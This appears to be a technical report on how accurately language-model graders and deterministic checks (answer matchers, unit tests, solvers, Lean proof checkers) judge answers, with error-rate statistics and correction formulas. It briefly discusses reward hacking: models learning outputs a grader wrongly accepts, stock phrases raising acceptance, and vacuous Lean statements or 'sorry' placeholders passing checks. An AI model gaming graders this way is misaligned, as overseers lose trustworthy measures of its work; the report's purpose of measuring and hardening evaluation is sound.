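# Language-model graders and deterministic checks: how well they judge correct answers and equivalent tasks

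## What graders decide and how their errors are counted

A model grader, also called an LLM judge or model-based verifier, is a language model that gives a verdict on an answer or a task. Some graders are general-purpose models following a written prompt, and others are smaller models trained only for grading. In a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing models, the share of answers that the grader accepts becomes the tested model's score. In reinforcement learning, the verdict on each answer becomes the reward, and training makes the model more likely to give whatever answers earn a high reward. People who rewrite or translate benchmark questions also use graders to check whether the new version is equivalent to the original.

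The main alternative to a language-model grader is a deterministic check, a program that always returns the same verdict for the same input. Examples include answer matchers, test suites, solvers and proof checkers. Many checks of either kind compare a response with a reference answer, which is stored with the question and can be wrong.

### Three questions

Graders face three different questions, and a check that settles one of them may be no use for another.

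A grader may have to decide whether a response is correct, given a reference answer. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a problem that starts with 8 and alternates between taking the square root and squaring, for five steps in all. The reference answer is 2√2 and the response ends with √8. The response is correct because the two are equal and the problem doesn't ask for a particular form.

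A grader that decides whether two answers are equivalent compares them without considering the question. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) gives the example of "1/2" and "0.5", which are equal although the strings differ. An answer equivalent to the reference is usually correct, but not always. If the problem asks for the simplest radical form, √8 is wrong even though it equals 2√2. Under Liu and colleagues' rules, annotators reject an unsimplified formula when the question asks for simplification. A response can also be correct without being equivalent to the reference, as when the reference lists several acceptable answers, the question asks for only one, and the response names one of them.

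A grader may have to decide whether two task statements ask the same thing. They count as equivalent only if they share their conditions, their goal and their set of correct answers. For example, "How many positive integers below 20 are divisible by 3?" is not equivalent to the same question with "up to and including 20" in place of "below 20". The answer to both is six, so comparing answers would not reveal the changed condition. With 21 in place of 20, the answers would be six and seven.

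### How deterministic checks work

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes an answer matcher as a program that extracts a piece of text, normalizes it and compares it with the reference answer. Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* is a widely used open-source example for mathematics.

1. *Extraction.* The program searches the response for something that looks like a final answer. It tries its search patterns in order, from the most specific answer format to the most general, and where a pattern matches several times it starts with the last match.
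2. *Normalization.* It cleans the extracted text, repairs malformed fractions, turns "10%" into 0.1 and "10 cm" into 10, and converts the result into an expression in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. Each of these conveniences has a price: a step that turns "10 cm" into 10 also discards the evidence that a response used the wrong unit.
3. *Comparison.* It compares the two strings, then the structure of the two expressions (so that a + b matches b + a), then their numerical values within a set precision, and it tests whether their difference simplifies to zero. Sets and matrices need a comparison element by element.

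A correct answer can fail at any of these steps. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists cases from an older matcher that looked for one fixed closing sentence. The matcher found no answer in a response that boxed the correct number but lacked that sentence. In another response, it found the answer but could not parse it because it was a union of two intervals. It extracted and parsed a third answer, but the comparison failed because the matcher did no rounding and treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different.

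Matchers differ mostly in how thoroughly they check whether two answers are equivalent. The simplest matcher described in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) relies mainly on string matching, so it cannot recognize mathematical equivalence. The procedure in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares strings first and uses symbolic verification if they differ. The matcher in *CWM* (2025), the report on a code-generation model, generates a set of equivalent expressions for each answer and accepts if the two sets overlap.

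Some design decisions are judgements about which answers should count as correct. For example, a relative tolerance of one part in ten thousand accepts 0.33333 for 1/3 but rejects 0.333. Math-Verify is also deliberately asymmetric, in that it accepts the interval (1, 2) when the reference is the inequality 1 < x < 2, but rejects the inequality when the reference is the interval. Hugging Face designed it this way because a model asked to solve an inequality could otherwise earn credit by copying it.

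A matcher may also return no verdict, because the parser crashes or the computation runs out of time. Xin treats this separately from rejection. An error count that combined the two would give a program credit for rejecting every wrong answer of some type when it had crashed on all of them.

**Unit tests.** Code often has no single correct text to match, so the check runs the program on chosen inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the tests use [1, 2, 3] and [4, 9]. An incorrect function that returns the last element would pass both. Passing a test suite shows that the program behaved as expected on those inputs, and the strength of that evidence depends on who chose the inputs and how well they chose them.

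**Solvers.** A constraint solver takes a set of conditions in a formal language and searches for values that satisfy them all, or shows that none exist. To check the answer x = 7 to a puzzle, one can run the solver on the puzzle's conditions alone, then again with the added condition that x is not 7. If only the first run finds a solution, 7 is the only possible answer. A solver can also compare two tasks. If "below 20" and "at most 20" are written as constraints on an integer, it can return 20 as a value that only the second allows. The solver cannot confirm that the constraints match the English sentence, because it receives only the constraints, which a person or model wrote beforehand.

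The same limit applies to programs that check scientific calculations. The checker in *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) re-executes each step of a solution, compares the numbers within a tolerance and tests whether the units agree, treating joules and kg·m²/s² as equivalent. This catches arithmetic errors and mismatched units, but the system relies on a neural model to judge whether the step used the right physical law.

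**Proof checkers.** Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel does the checking. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that the software producing a proof can be arbitrarily complicated, because its output must be in the kernel's own language, where the kernel can check it. Users therefore don't need to trust the software that found the proof, which makes Lean attractive for checking the output of language models.

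The guarantee covers only the formal statement. The official Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. For example, no natural number is less than zero, so a theorem that begins "for every natural number n with n < 0" has a valid proof whatever it goes on to claim. If a model adds such a condition when translating a problem into Lean, the kernel will accept the proof even though the original problem remains unsolved.

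In Lean, the editor can mark a theorem as proved even when a lemma it depends on contains "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof. A command that lists the theorem's axioms reveals the placeholder. The Lean Language Reference treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as coming from an untrusted source, and recommends a stricter tool for such proofs. A trusted person writes the statement in a separate file, and the tool builds the submitted proof in isolation, replays it through the kernel and confirms that it proves exactly that statement. The Reference lists human error in the trusted file as a remaining risk.

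### How a model grader works

A model grader replaces these rules with a prompt. The main prompt in *CompassVerifier*, which is typical, contains the original question, the reference answer, the response and a list of criteria. The grader must reply with a single letter, A for correct, B for incorrect or C for invalid. Invalid responses include those that break off midway, repeat themselves endlessly or refuse to answer. Other versions of the prompt require a step-by-step analysis before the letter. When there is no single reference answer, as with an essay or a medical recommendation, the grader often uses a rubric instead, which lists the points a good response should satisfy.

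In their prompt, Liu and colleagues instruct the grader not to solve the problem again, to compare only the final answer and ignore errors in the reasoning, and to always treat the reference as correct. The grader is therefore meant to pass a response that reaches the right answer by a false argument, as well as one that repeats a mistake in the answer key.

A grader has an advantage over a matcher because it also receives the question. Whether √8 is acceptable for 2√2 depends on whether the problem asked for simplification, which a program that receives only the two expressions cannot determine. In one of Liu and colleagues' cases, the task is to sort words alphabetically, and the response lists the right words but puts "octennial" before "ocean". The response is therefore wrong, but the same mismatch would not matter if the question had asked for an unordered set.

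This flexibility makes the verdict less predictable. A language model normally samples its output, so two runs on the same prompt can disagree. Turning off sampling removes most of this variation, but the verdict still depends on how the criteria are worded. For instance, one of the *CompassVerifier* prompts allows a 1% tolerance for floating-point numbers, while the others give no such figure.

Grading without a reference is harder than grading with one. Instead of deciding whether two answers agree, the grader has to work out the answer itself or find the flaw in someone else's reasoning, so its verdicts are likely to be worst on problems it could not solve. Liu and colleagues call judgement against a reference "objective" and use "subjective" for the setting where a grader without one scores a response or picks the better of two. These labels describe the set-up, so grading a mathematical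 answer without a reference counts as subjective even though the problem has a right answer. Checks of task equivalence fall between the two settings because the grader can compare the rewrite with the original statement but usually has no key that records whether the rewrite is faithful.

### Counting the errors

A grader makes a *false acceptance* when it passes a wrong answer or a changed task, and a *false rejection* when it fails a right answer or a faithful task. The invented counts below are for three graders that each judge the same 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong.

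| Grader | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Agreement with the truth | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 880 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 90% | 0.24 |
| B | 810 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 90% | 0.59 |
| Accepts everything | 900 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90% | 0 |

All three graders agree with the truth 90% of the time, even though Grader A passes 80 of the 100 wrong answers and the last grader does not look at the answers at all. Wrong answers make up so little of the set that a grader can misjudge most of them and barely lower its agreement. The same problem arises in checking rewritten tasks, if most rewrites are faithful and the goal is to find the few that changed the task.

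The *false acceptance rate* avoids this problem because it is the share of wrong answers that a grader accepts, which is 80 out of 100 for grader A, or 80%, and 10% for grader B. The *false rejection rate* is the share of right answers that a grader rejects, which is 20 out of 900 for A, or about 2%, and 10% for B. Which grader is better depends on whether it matters more to keep right answers, as A does, or to catch wrong ones, as B does.

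*Precision* is the share of accepted answers that are right. For A it is 880 out of 960, or 92%, only slightly above the 90% of all answers that were right. *Recall* is the share of right answers that the grader accepts, here 880 out of 900, or 98%. It equals one minus the false rejection rate. Both figures treat "right" as the positive class. A paper that aims to detect errors may treat "wrong" as the positive class instead, and then the same grader has a precision of 50% (20 of its 40 rejections were correct) and a recall of 20%. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) object to precision partly because it depends on this choice. They also object to F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, because it leaves out correct rejections.

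*Cohen's kappa* corrects agreement for chance. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement that two independent raters with the same overall acceptance rates would reach, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Grader A accepts 96% of the answers and 90% are right, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.96 × 0.90 + 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.868. Its actual agreement is 0.900, so its kappa is (0.900 − 0.868) / (1 − 0.868), or 0.24. A grader that accepts everything scores 0, but kappa also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. Grader B, with both error rates fixed at 10%, scores 0.59 here and would score 0.80 on a set that was half right and half wrong. Collot and colleagues add that kappa measures consistency between two raters, not accuracy against a known truth.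 They prefer *balanced accuracy*, the average of the shares of right and wrong answers that the grader judges correctly. It is 59% for A, 90% for B and 50% for the grader that accepts everything, and it does not change with the mix if the two error rates stay the same.

No formula can make up for having too few wrong answers. A random sample of 50 answers from this set would contain about five wrong ones, too few to reliably distinguish a grader that passes half of all wrong answers from one that passes most of them.

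The table's counts also depend on knowing which 900 answers are right, but a stored reference may be wrong and a test suite may be faulty. A matcher rejects notation it cannot parse, a proof checker verifies only the formal statement, and a model grader can misread either of the answers it compares. Pairing two checks changes which errors get through, but either check can still be wrong. Each has to be validated against something else, such as human labels or cases built so that the right verdict is known. The rest of this report examines how well model graders and deterministic checks hold up under that validation, and in which direction they err.

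## What can be derived about imperfect graders and paired checks

Let P be the pass rate that a grader reports for a model, and T the true share of right answers. A grader with false acceptance rate FA and false rejection rate FR accepts a fraction 1 − FR of the right answers and a fraction FA of the wrong ones. On average, then,

P = (1 − FR) × T + FA × (1 − T) = FA + (1 − FA − FR) × T.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) plots this line for a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. The pass rate is 60% when half the answers are right and 84% when 90% are right. The two kinds of error cancel where T = FA / (FA + FR), which is 75% for this grader. Systems below that point score too high, and systems above it score too low. A real gain of ten points raises the pass rate by only six.

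Solving the equation for T gives a correction:

T = (P − FA) / (1 − FA − FR).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the grader above, a pass rate of 84% gives an estimated share of correct answers of (0.84 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 90%.

The denominator is called Youden's index, or J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, and balanced accuracy is (1 + J) / 2. In the previous section's table, graders A and B both have 90% agreement, but J is 0.18 for A and 0.80 for B. Because the correction divides by J, a one-point error in the pass rate becomes an error of more than five points for A and 1.25 points for B.

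The correction fixes the average but doesn't change any individual verdict. It also needs error rates that are accurate for the answers being graded. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive the same relation for training rewards, assuming that every wrong answer has the same chance of being accepted, every right answer has the same chance of being rejected, and the two rates add up to less than 1. They acknowledge that real graders break the first assumption, for example when a stock phrase in a response makes acceptance more likely. Average error rates still give the right correction if they were measured on the same mix of answers, but they may be badly off for a different mix.

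### Comparing two systems

If a grader has the same error rates on two systems, the gap between their pass rates is J times the true gap, where J is the share of right answers the grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. When J is between 0 and 1, the measured gap is smaller than the true gap but has the right sign. If the error rates differ between systems, the sign can flip. Suppose system X gets 70% of its answers right and system Y gets 65%. The grader rejects 15% of X's right answers and accepts 10% of its wrong ones, so X scores 62.5%. Y's answers are easier to read, and the grader rejects only 5% of its right answers and accepts 20% of its wrong ones. Y therefore scores 68.8% and appears to be better than X by about six points.

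Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data when comparing two open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the biology questions in the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but according to the raw verdicts of two graders it was 12.7 and 11.5 points less accurate, with 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero. Both graders were far worse at judging Gemma's answers (J = 0.09 and 0.18) than Qwen's (J = 0.38 and 0.53).

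Correcting the scores with one shared set of error rates for both models made this worse, moving Fiedler's estimated gap to −33 and −22 points. Using separate error rates for each model avoided a confident wrong answer, but the intervals were about 100 points wide, too wide to be useful. In mathematics, where the two models were practically tied, the difference in J was small enough to be chance. Correcting with shared error rates still gave Qwen a confident lead of six to nine points, so error rates are not safe to share just because a test finds no difference in J.

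*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when a grader without a reference answer judges models better than itself, it can, in the extreme case, reverse their ranking. For example, a grader might answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and use its own answers as the key. Model X is right wherever the grader is right and also corrects a quarter of the grader's mistakes, so its accuracy is 85%. Model Y does the same but corrects half of the mistakes, so its accuracy is 90%. The grader counts each correction as an error, so it gives X 95% and Y 90%. The paper found a milder effect with real models. When Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on the multiple-choice test MMLU, supplied the key, the order of the ten leading models changed considerably but did not fully reverse.

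Even a grader that usually agrees with the truth may be unable to rank similar systems. Dorner and colleagues show that a grader that agrees with the truth at rate r can misstate a score by up to 1 − r in either direction. Without further assumptions, it can therefore reliably rank two systems only if their scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 95% agreement, this threshold is ten percentage points, which is more than the usual gap between leading models.

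### Pairing a deterministic check with a grader

Answer matchers for mathematics err mostly by rejecting right answers. Gupta and Joshi report that these matchers have a precision of at least 0.99 and an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93. If 600 of 1,000 answers are right, a matcher with a recall of 0.86 and no false acceptances accepts 516, so the measured accuracy is 51.6% instead of 60%. Of the 484 answers it rejects, 84 are right.

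In an either-accepts cascade, a model grader reviews those 484 answers. Suppose it accepts 80% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. That adds about 67 right answers and 40 wrong ones, which brings the cascade's figure to 62.3%. This is much closer to the true 60% than the rule's figure, but partly because the 40 wrong answers accepted offset the 17 right ones still rejected.

The offset depends on how hard the benchmark is. If only 200 of the 1,000 answers are right, the rule gives a score of 17.2%, which is 2.8 points too low. The grader accepts 22 of the right answers the rule missed, but also 80 wrong ones, so the cascade gives 27.4%, which is 7.4 points too high. On a hard benchmark, there are few missed right answers for the grader to recover and many wrong answers it might accept.

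Youden's index (J) compares the rule and the cascade independently of the mix of correct and wrong answers. J is 0.86 for the rule alone and 0.872 for the cascade, a very small gain. When the rule accepts no wrong answers, the cascade raises J only if the share of correct answers the rule rejects, times the fraction of those the grader rescues, exceeds the share of wrong answers the grader accepts. Here the product is 0.112 and the share of wrong answers accepted is 0.10. If the rule's recall were 0.93, the same grader would lower J.

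Requiring both the rule and the grader to accept an answer can lower the reported score but never raise it. The grader must also approve the 516 answers that the rule accepted, and if it again accepts 80% of right answers, 413 remain and the score drops from 51.6% to 41.3%. This loss has no offsetting benefit, because the rule had accepted no wrong answers. The grader might well do better on answers tidy enough for a rule to parse, but even a perfect grader would only keep the score at 51.6%.

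The gate is worth using when the deterministic check errs by accepting wrong answers. Suppose the 1,000 answers are programs, and a thin test suite passes all 600 correct ones and 100 of the 400 wrong ones. The table shows the same grader paired with each check.

| Design | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule alone | 516 | 0 | 51.6% |
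| Strict rule, either accepts | 583 | 40 | 62.3% |
| Strict rule, both must accept | 413 | 0 | 41.3% |
| Thin tests alone | 600 | 100 | 70.0% |
| Thin tests, either accepts | 600 | 130 | 73.0% |
| Thin tests, both must accept | 480 | 10 | 49.0% |

With the thin tests, the gate cuts the number of wrong programs from 100 to 10 but also discards 120 good ones. This makes it poor for measuring a score, since 49% is further from the truth than 70%, but reasonable for selecting material when a wrong item does more harm than a missing one. That is often true of training data and rewritten tasks, because the person building the set can usually generate more candidates. A cascade is suitable for measuring a score when the deterministic check almost never accepts a wrong answer, the benchmark is not too hard, and someone has measured how often the grader accepts wrong answers.

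The figure of 10 wrong programs assumes that the grader is as accurate on wrong programs that passed the tests as on other wrong programs. In the worst case, all 40 wrong programs that the grader would accept are among the 100 that passed the tests, and the grader rejects only 60 of those 100. The same caution applies to pairs of model graders, whose errors tend to be correlated. The benefit of any second check depends on how it performs on the items it receives from the first, and a published error rate over all answers doesn't measure that.

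### StudyBench, a cascade with published counts

*StudyBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a physics benchmark of textbook and olympiad problems. Its leaderboard uses an either-accepts cascade. A rule-based check runs first, with a separate procedure for each of nine answer types. Any response it rejects goes to a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which sees the problem, the reference solution and the response.

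To examine this cascade, Chen and colleagues collected 24 attempts by the model Qwen3-8B at each of 280 olympiad sub-problems, 6,720 attempts in total. The rule accepted 739. The grader reviewed the remaining 5,981 and accepted another 1,753, raising the score from 11.0% to 37.1%. The grader therefore accounts for more than two thirds of the accepted answers.

Many of the rescued answers are in forms that a rule could easily miss, such as rearranged equations, intervals written as inequalities, and k in place of k_B for Boltzmann's constant. Chen and colleagues conclude that the rule has a precision of 1 and a recall of 29.65%, but both numbers depend on assumptions. They assumed that the grader would have approved all 739 of the rule's acceptances, which makes the precision 1 by definition. They also took the cascade's verdict as the truth, which counts all 1,753 rescued answers as right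 and so assumes that the fallback made no false acceptances.

The grader passed 29.3% of the 5,981 answers it graded. The table counts the 739 answers accepted by the rule as correct and applies the correction formula to the rest under several assumed error rates, to show how much the result depends on those rates.

| Assumed false acceptance rate | Assumed false rejection rate | Right answers among the 5,981 | Corrected score |
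|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1,753 | 37.1% |
| 0% | 10% | 1,948 | 40.0% |
| 5% | 5% | 1,616 | 35.0% |
| 10% | 20% | 1,650 | 35.5% |
| 20% | 10% | 795 | 22.8% |
| 33.6% | 16.2% | −511 | none |

If the grader accepted one wrong answer in five, the true score would be about 23%, and the rule's recall would be 48% instead of 30%. If the grader were careful and rejected some right answers, the true score would be slightly above the published figure.

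The last row uses rates that Cai and colleagues measured for a language-model verifier on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, as Gupta and Joshi report them. These rates give an impossible negative number of right answers because a grader that accepts 33.6% of wrong answers would pass about 2,010 of the 5,981 even if every one were wrong, and the StudyBench grader passed only 1,753. The MATH-500 rates therefore cannot hold here. The same reasoning gives a loose upper limit without any human labels. As long as the grader accepts right answers at least as often as wrong ones, its false acceptance rate can't exceed its pass rate, so on these answers it is at most about 29%, give or take sampling error.

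A related problem affects how Cai and colleagues estimate a rule's false rejection rate during training. They send a random sample of the rule's rejections to a small model grader, count each one it accepts as a false rejection, and scale up the count. In the example with 600 right answers, the estimate would be 17%, when the true rate is 14%. With 200 right answers, the estimate would be 37%. A rule's recall can therefore look poor on hard problems because the grader accepts wrong answers.

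When a method trains on StudyBench's material, where a grading error would do more harm, Chen and colleagues use only the rule for the reward. They do this to avoid reward hacking, in which a model learns to produce whatever the grader wrongly accepts. The leaderboard is less protected because it counts a sub-problem as solved if any of eight attempts passes, so a false acceptance has eight chances to occur.

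### How many labelled cases validation takes

Suppose a grader is tested on n wrong answers and rejects them all. If its true false acceptance rate were r, the chance of this would be (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that rate is close to 3/n. A grader that rejects all of 30 wrong answers could still have a false acceptance rate of about 10%, and one that rejects all of 300 could still have a rate of about 1%. The approximation is too high for very small samples, but even the exact limit is 45% when a grader rejects all of five wrong answers.

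Only wrong answers count towards n. If 10% of the answers in a random sample are wrong, finding 300 of them takes about 3,000 labels. For a cascade, the wrong answers must also be ones the rule rejected, because the grader judges only rejected answers.

With a cascade like StudyBench's, it takes less work to inspect the rescued answers directly. If an expert checked 100 of the 1,753 and found them all right, at most about 3% of the rescues, or 53 answers, would be wrong, and the score could not be much below 36.3%. The 100 would have to come from different sub-problems, because each has 24 attempts and a grader that misreads a reference answer will probably repeat the mistake on similar responses. A separate sample of the 4,228 rejected answers could be used to estimate how many right ones the cascade still misses.

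When validation does turn up errors, the uncertainty in the measured rates carries over into the corrected score. Lee and colleagues give its size. With n graded answers, of which the human labels cover a separate set of m₀ wrong and m₁ right ones, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

[P(1 − P)/n + (1 − T)² × FA(1 − FA)/m₀ + T² × FR(1 − FR)/m₁] / J².

The first term shrinks as the grader judges more answers, which is easy to do. The other two shrink only with more human labels. Lee and colleagues build intervals from this formula and tested them in 10,000 simulated evaluations at each of 21 true scores, with 200 human labels per evaluation. Their intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time. An interval around the raw pass rate almost never did, except at a few values of T where the errors happened to cancel.

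In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels bring the interval below ten points for the grader with error rates of 30% and 10%. The example is unusually favourable because its pass rate is 30%, the same as the false acceptance rate, so the corrected score is zero and the lower half of the interval is cut off at zero. If half the answers are right, the variance formula gives an interval of about 18 points for 200 labels split evenly, and getting below ten points takes about 640. Choosing the split well helps somewhat. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of about ten labels of each kind, then assign more of the labels to wrong answers if the grader errs mostly by accepting or if its pass rate is low.

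### How many human labels a grader can save

The same 200 labels could instead be used to score a random sample of the system's own answers, without a grader. At a true score of 50%, the interval would then be about 14 points wide, narrower than the 18 points from the corrected grader. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is worthwhile. If half the answers are right and the grader's two error rates are equal, both rates must be below about 15%, and the requirement gets stricter as the true score moves away from 50%. They tested seven current graders against this requirement using Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. None met it, though the strongest, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came close. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, which is easier.

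Prediction-powered inference, a different estimator, avoids doing worse than human labels alone. It takes the grader's pass rate on a large set and adjusts it by the average difference between human and grader verdicts on a small labelled set. If the grader passes 62% of the large set and 60% of the labelled set, and humans pass 55% of the labelled set, the estimate is 62 − 5 = 57%. A weighting factor reduces the grader's influence when its verdicts carry little information.

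Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method for right-or-wrong scores does better than this one when the labels are chosen at random and nothing is known beforehand about the grader's errors. They also show that the grader can replace at most a share ρ² of the human labels, however many answers it judges, where ρ is the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. If the grader is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model it evaluates, ρ² is at most one half, so the grader can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

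Graders A and B from the previous section satisfy this condition exactly, since both agree with the truth 90% of the time on a model that is right 90% of the time. A's ρ² is 0.07 and B's is 0.39. Matching the precision of 1,000 human labels would still take about 926 human labels with A and 610 with B. The condition is so restrictive because a grader that accepts everything also meets it, and that grader saves no labels. By symmetry, the limit also holds on a very hard benchmark if the grader agrees with the truth no more often than one that rejects everything.

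In experiments with models from 2023 and 2024, the possible savings mostly stayed below the limit of a factor of two, and on MMLU often well below it. The exception on MMLU was a leading model judging the far weaker Llama 2 7B. The possible savings increased slightly when the grader reported a probability instead of a yes or no. The limit rises to a factor of four if the grader makes half as many errors as the evaluated model. Savings may therefore be larger for graders that are given a reference answer, because their task is easier.

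Another way around the limit is to reuse error rates measured earlier, so that each new model needs no labels of its own. Lee and colleagues defend their correction partly on the ground that it remains unbiased when the share of right answers changes between the labelled set and the test, as long as the grader's error rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference becomes biased under that change. In Fiedler's biology results, where the error rates changed with the model, prediction-powered inference with labels for each model at least found the right winner, although it put the lead at 14 to 15 points instead of 4.8. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader without reference answers whose false acceptance rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model it judged got stronger, so the assumption of stable error rates is weakest for the new models that people most want to evaluate without new labels. *Robust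 LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) compromises by building the grader's error rates into the estimate and allowing them to differ between groups of outputs.

Fiedler recommends that evaluations report both error rates and J with intervals, state whether the compared models share the same error rates, and give the difference in J between them. When J is low or differs greatly between models, he advises weakening the claim rather than choosing the estimator that gives the most favourable result.

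## Tests in which the right verdict is known by construction

A tester can measure a grader's error rates without human labels by editing reference answers in ways known to preserve or change their value. If the reference is 12 and the edit adds a space after it, the value is unchanged, so a grader that rejects the result has made a false rejection. If the edit turns 12 into 13, a grader that accepts it has made a false acceptance. Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. It takes little work, because a few dozen edits applied to a few thousand answers produce tens of thousands of cases.

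Each label is correct only if the edit has its intended effect. Rewriting 1/2 as 0.5 preserves the value exactly, but 1/3 has no finite decimal form. Replacing 2√2 with √8 also preserves the value but can violate an instruction to simplify. *AutoVerifier* (2026) notes that whether a rounded number or one with a unit counts as equivalent depends on the question and the scoring criterion. The method is therefore most reliable for changes of notation. It also works on whole tasks and formal statements, where a tester can change a condition and see whether the check detects it.

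### How often matchers reject equivalent answers

Xin used this method in September 2026 to audit four configurations of answer matchers. Two were versions of Hugging Face's Math-Verify, one set to look only for LaTeX (the markup in which models usually write formulas) and the other only for plain expressions such as 1/2. The third was a string normalizer from the DeepSeekMath project, which cleans up the text before comparing it. The fourth was a cascade that compares strings, then numerical values, then symbolic expressions.

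Xin started from 4,990 reference answers, of which 2,990 came from the mathematics collections GSM8K, MATH and Big-Math. The other 2,000 were synthetic, because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the collected answers. Xin then applied 43 transformations in 14 groups, which produced 307,420 verdicts. Some transformations preserved the meaning and some changed it. Whether others, such as adding a unit, were acceptable depended on what the matcher was designed to handle.

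For each matcher, Xin decided which groups of edits were in scope, so that a program not designed to parse sets would not be penalized for rejecting them. The third column below gives Xin's headline figures, which range from 53.8% to 95.2%. The number of variants in scope differs between matchers, although Xin describes this range as a spread on identical inputs. The last column uses Xin's counts to recalculate the figures for all four matchers on the same 31,266 equivalent variants.

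| Matcher | Variants in scope | Accepted, in scope | Verdict returned, in scope | Accepted, all 31,266 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String normalizer | 28,570 | 95.2% | 100% | 87% |
| Three-step cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX only | 31,266 | 79.9% | 100% | 80% |
| Math-Verify, plain only | 22,953 | 53.8% | 100% | 42% |

When the matchers are compared on the same inputs, the string normalizer no longer leads and the spread widens slightly. The choice of matcher clearly matters, but the ranking at the top depends on which failures Xin excused.

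The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent variants, or about 15,600 pairs. These variants include 8,313 that Xin had ruled out of scope for the plain-expression configuration, and Xin's rejection rates imply that at least 7,200 of the disagreements were among them. The two configurations disagreed on at most 37% of the remaining variants, which both were supposed to handle.

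Most rejections came from formatting rather than mathematics. Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the LaTeX configuration's in-scope failures and 74.1% of the plain configuration's. Both accepted \frac{1}{2} but rejected it when a period or line break followed it. The LaTeX configuration made no errors on 2,062 unreduced fractions.

These shares partly reflect how Xin built the test, because about half of the variants (15,704 of 31,266) are whitespace and punctuation edits. The LaTeX configuration rejected 37.2% of these edits and about 3% of the other variants. If the edits made up a tenth of the variants instead of half, its acceptance rate would be about 94%, not 80%. The plain configuration would still do badly, since it rejected about 38% of the other variants in its scope, mostly because of the markers that open and close a formula.

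Xin reports acceptance rates, without calling rejections errors, for edits whose correct verdict depends on the matcher's design. The LaTeX configuration accepted 75.1% of boxed answers, the plain configuration accepted 8.0%, and the string normalizer accepted none. The LaTeX configuration accepted every number in scientific notation, and the other two accepted none. Even the most tolerant of the three accepted fewer than half of the answers that began with "The answer is". A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluators report which matcher and settings they used and how they extracted the answers.

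### Rejections and missing verdicts

Xin ran each comparison in its own process with a five-second limit and logged crashes and timeouts, to distinguish rejections from missing verdicts. *Coverage*, the share of inputs that get a verdict, was 100% for three matchers and 87.3% for the cascade. The cascade accepted every equivalent variant that it judged. All of its missing verdicts were for the 3,967 variants it could not parse, which included every set and every unreduced fraction. For those two groups, Xin lists the cascade's error rate as not applicable instead of zero.

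The string normalizer and the cascade appear to fail mostly on the same inputs, though according to Xin they fail for opposite reasons, since the normalizer rejects answers and the cascade crashes. The string normalizer rejected about 4,080 of the 31,266 equivalent variants. The cascade could judge only about 110 of these, so the rest must be nearly all of the 3,967 on which it crashed. Knowing whether a checker rejected an answer or crashed helps a programmer find the fault, but it doesn't change the reward for a correct answer if the training script gives zero in both cases.

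### Tolerance errors

Xin's clearest example of a false acceptance comes from the cascade's numerical step. It accepts an answer a for a reference r if the difference is at most one ten-thousandth of the reference:

|a − r| ≤ 0.0001 × |r|.

The cascade allows a difference of 0.1 from a reference of 1,000, so it rejects 1,001. It allows a difference of 1 from a reference of 10,000, so it accepts 10,001. With a reference of one million, it would accept an answer that was off by 100.

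Xin tested four matchers on 1,287 answers that were off by one. Three of them rejected every answer. The fourth, the cascade, rejected all 1,081 answers whose reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose reference was 10,000 or more. Its overall false acceptance rate was 16.0%, but that rate depends on the mix of small and large references in the test. The rate would be zero on a benchmark where every reference is below 10,000 and 100% on one where every reference is 10,000 or more, so using 16% in the correction formula from the previous section would give the wrong result for both.

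A fixed margin has the reverse problem. A margin of 0.0001 would reject 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000, but accept 0.00015 when the correct answer is 0.0001, an error of 50%. Comparing whole numbers exactly works for counts, but 10,000 could also be a rounded measurement, and a grader can only tell which it is from the question.

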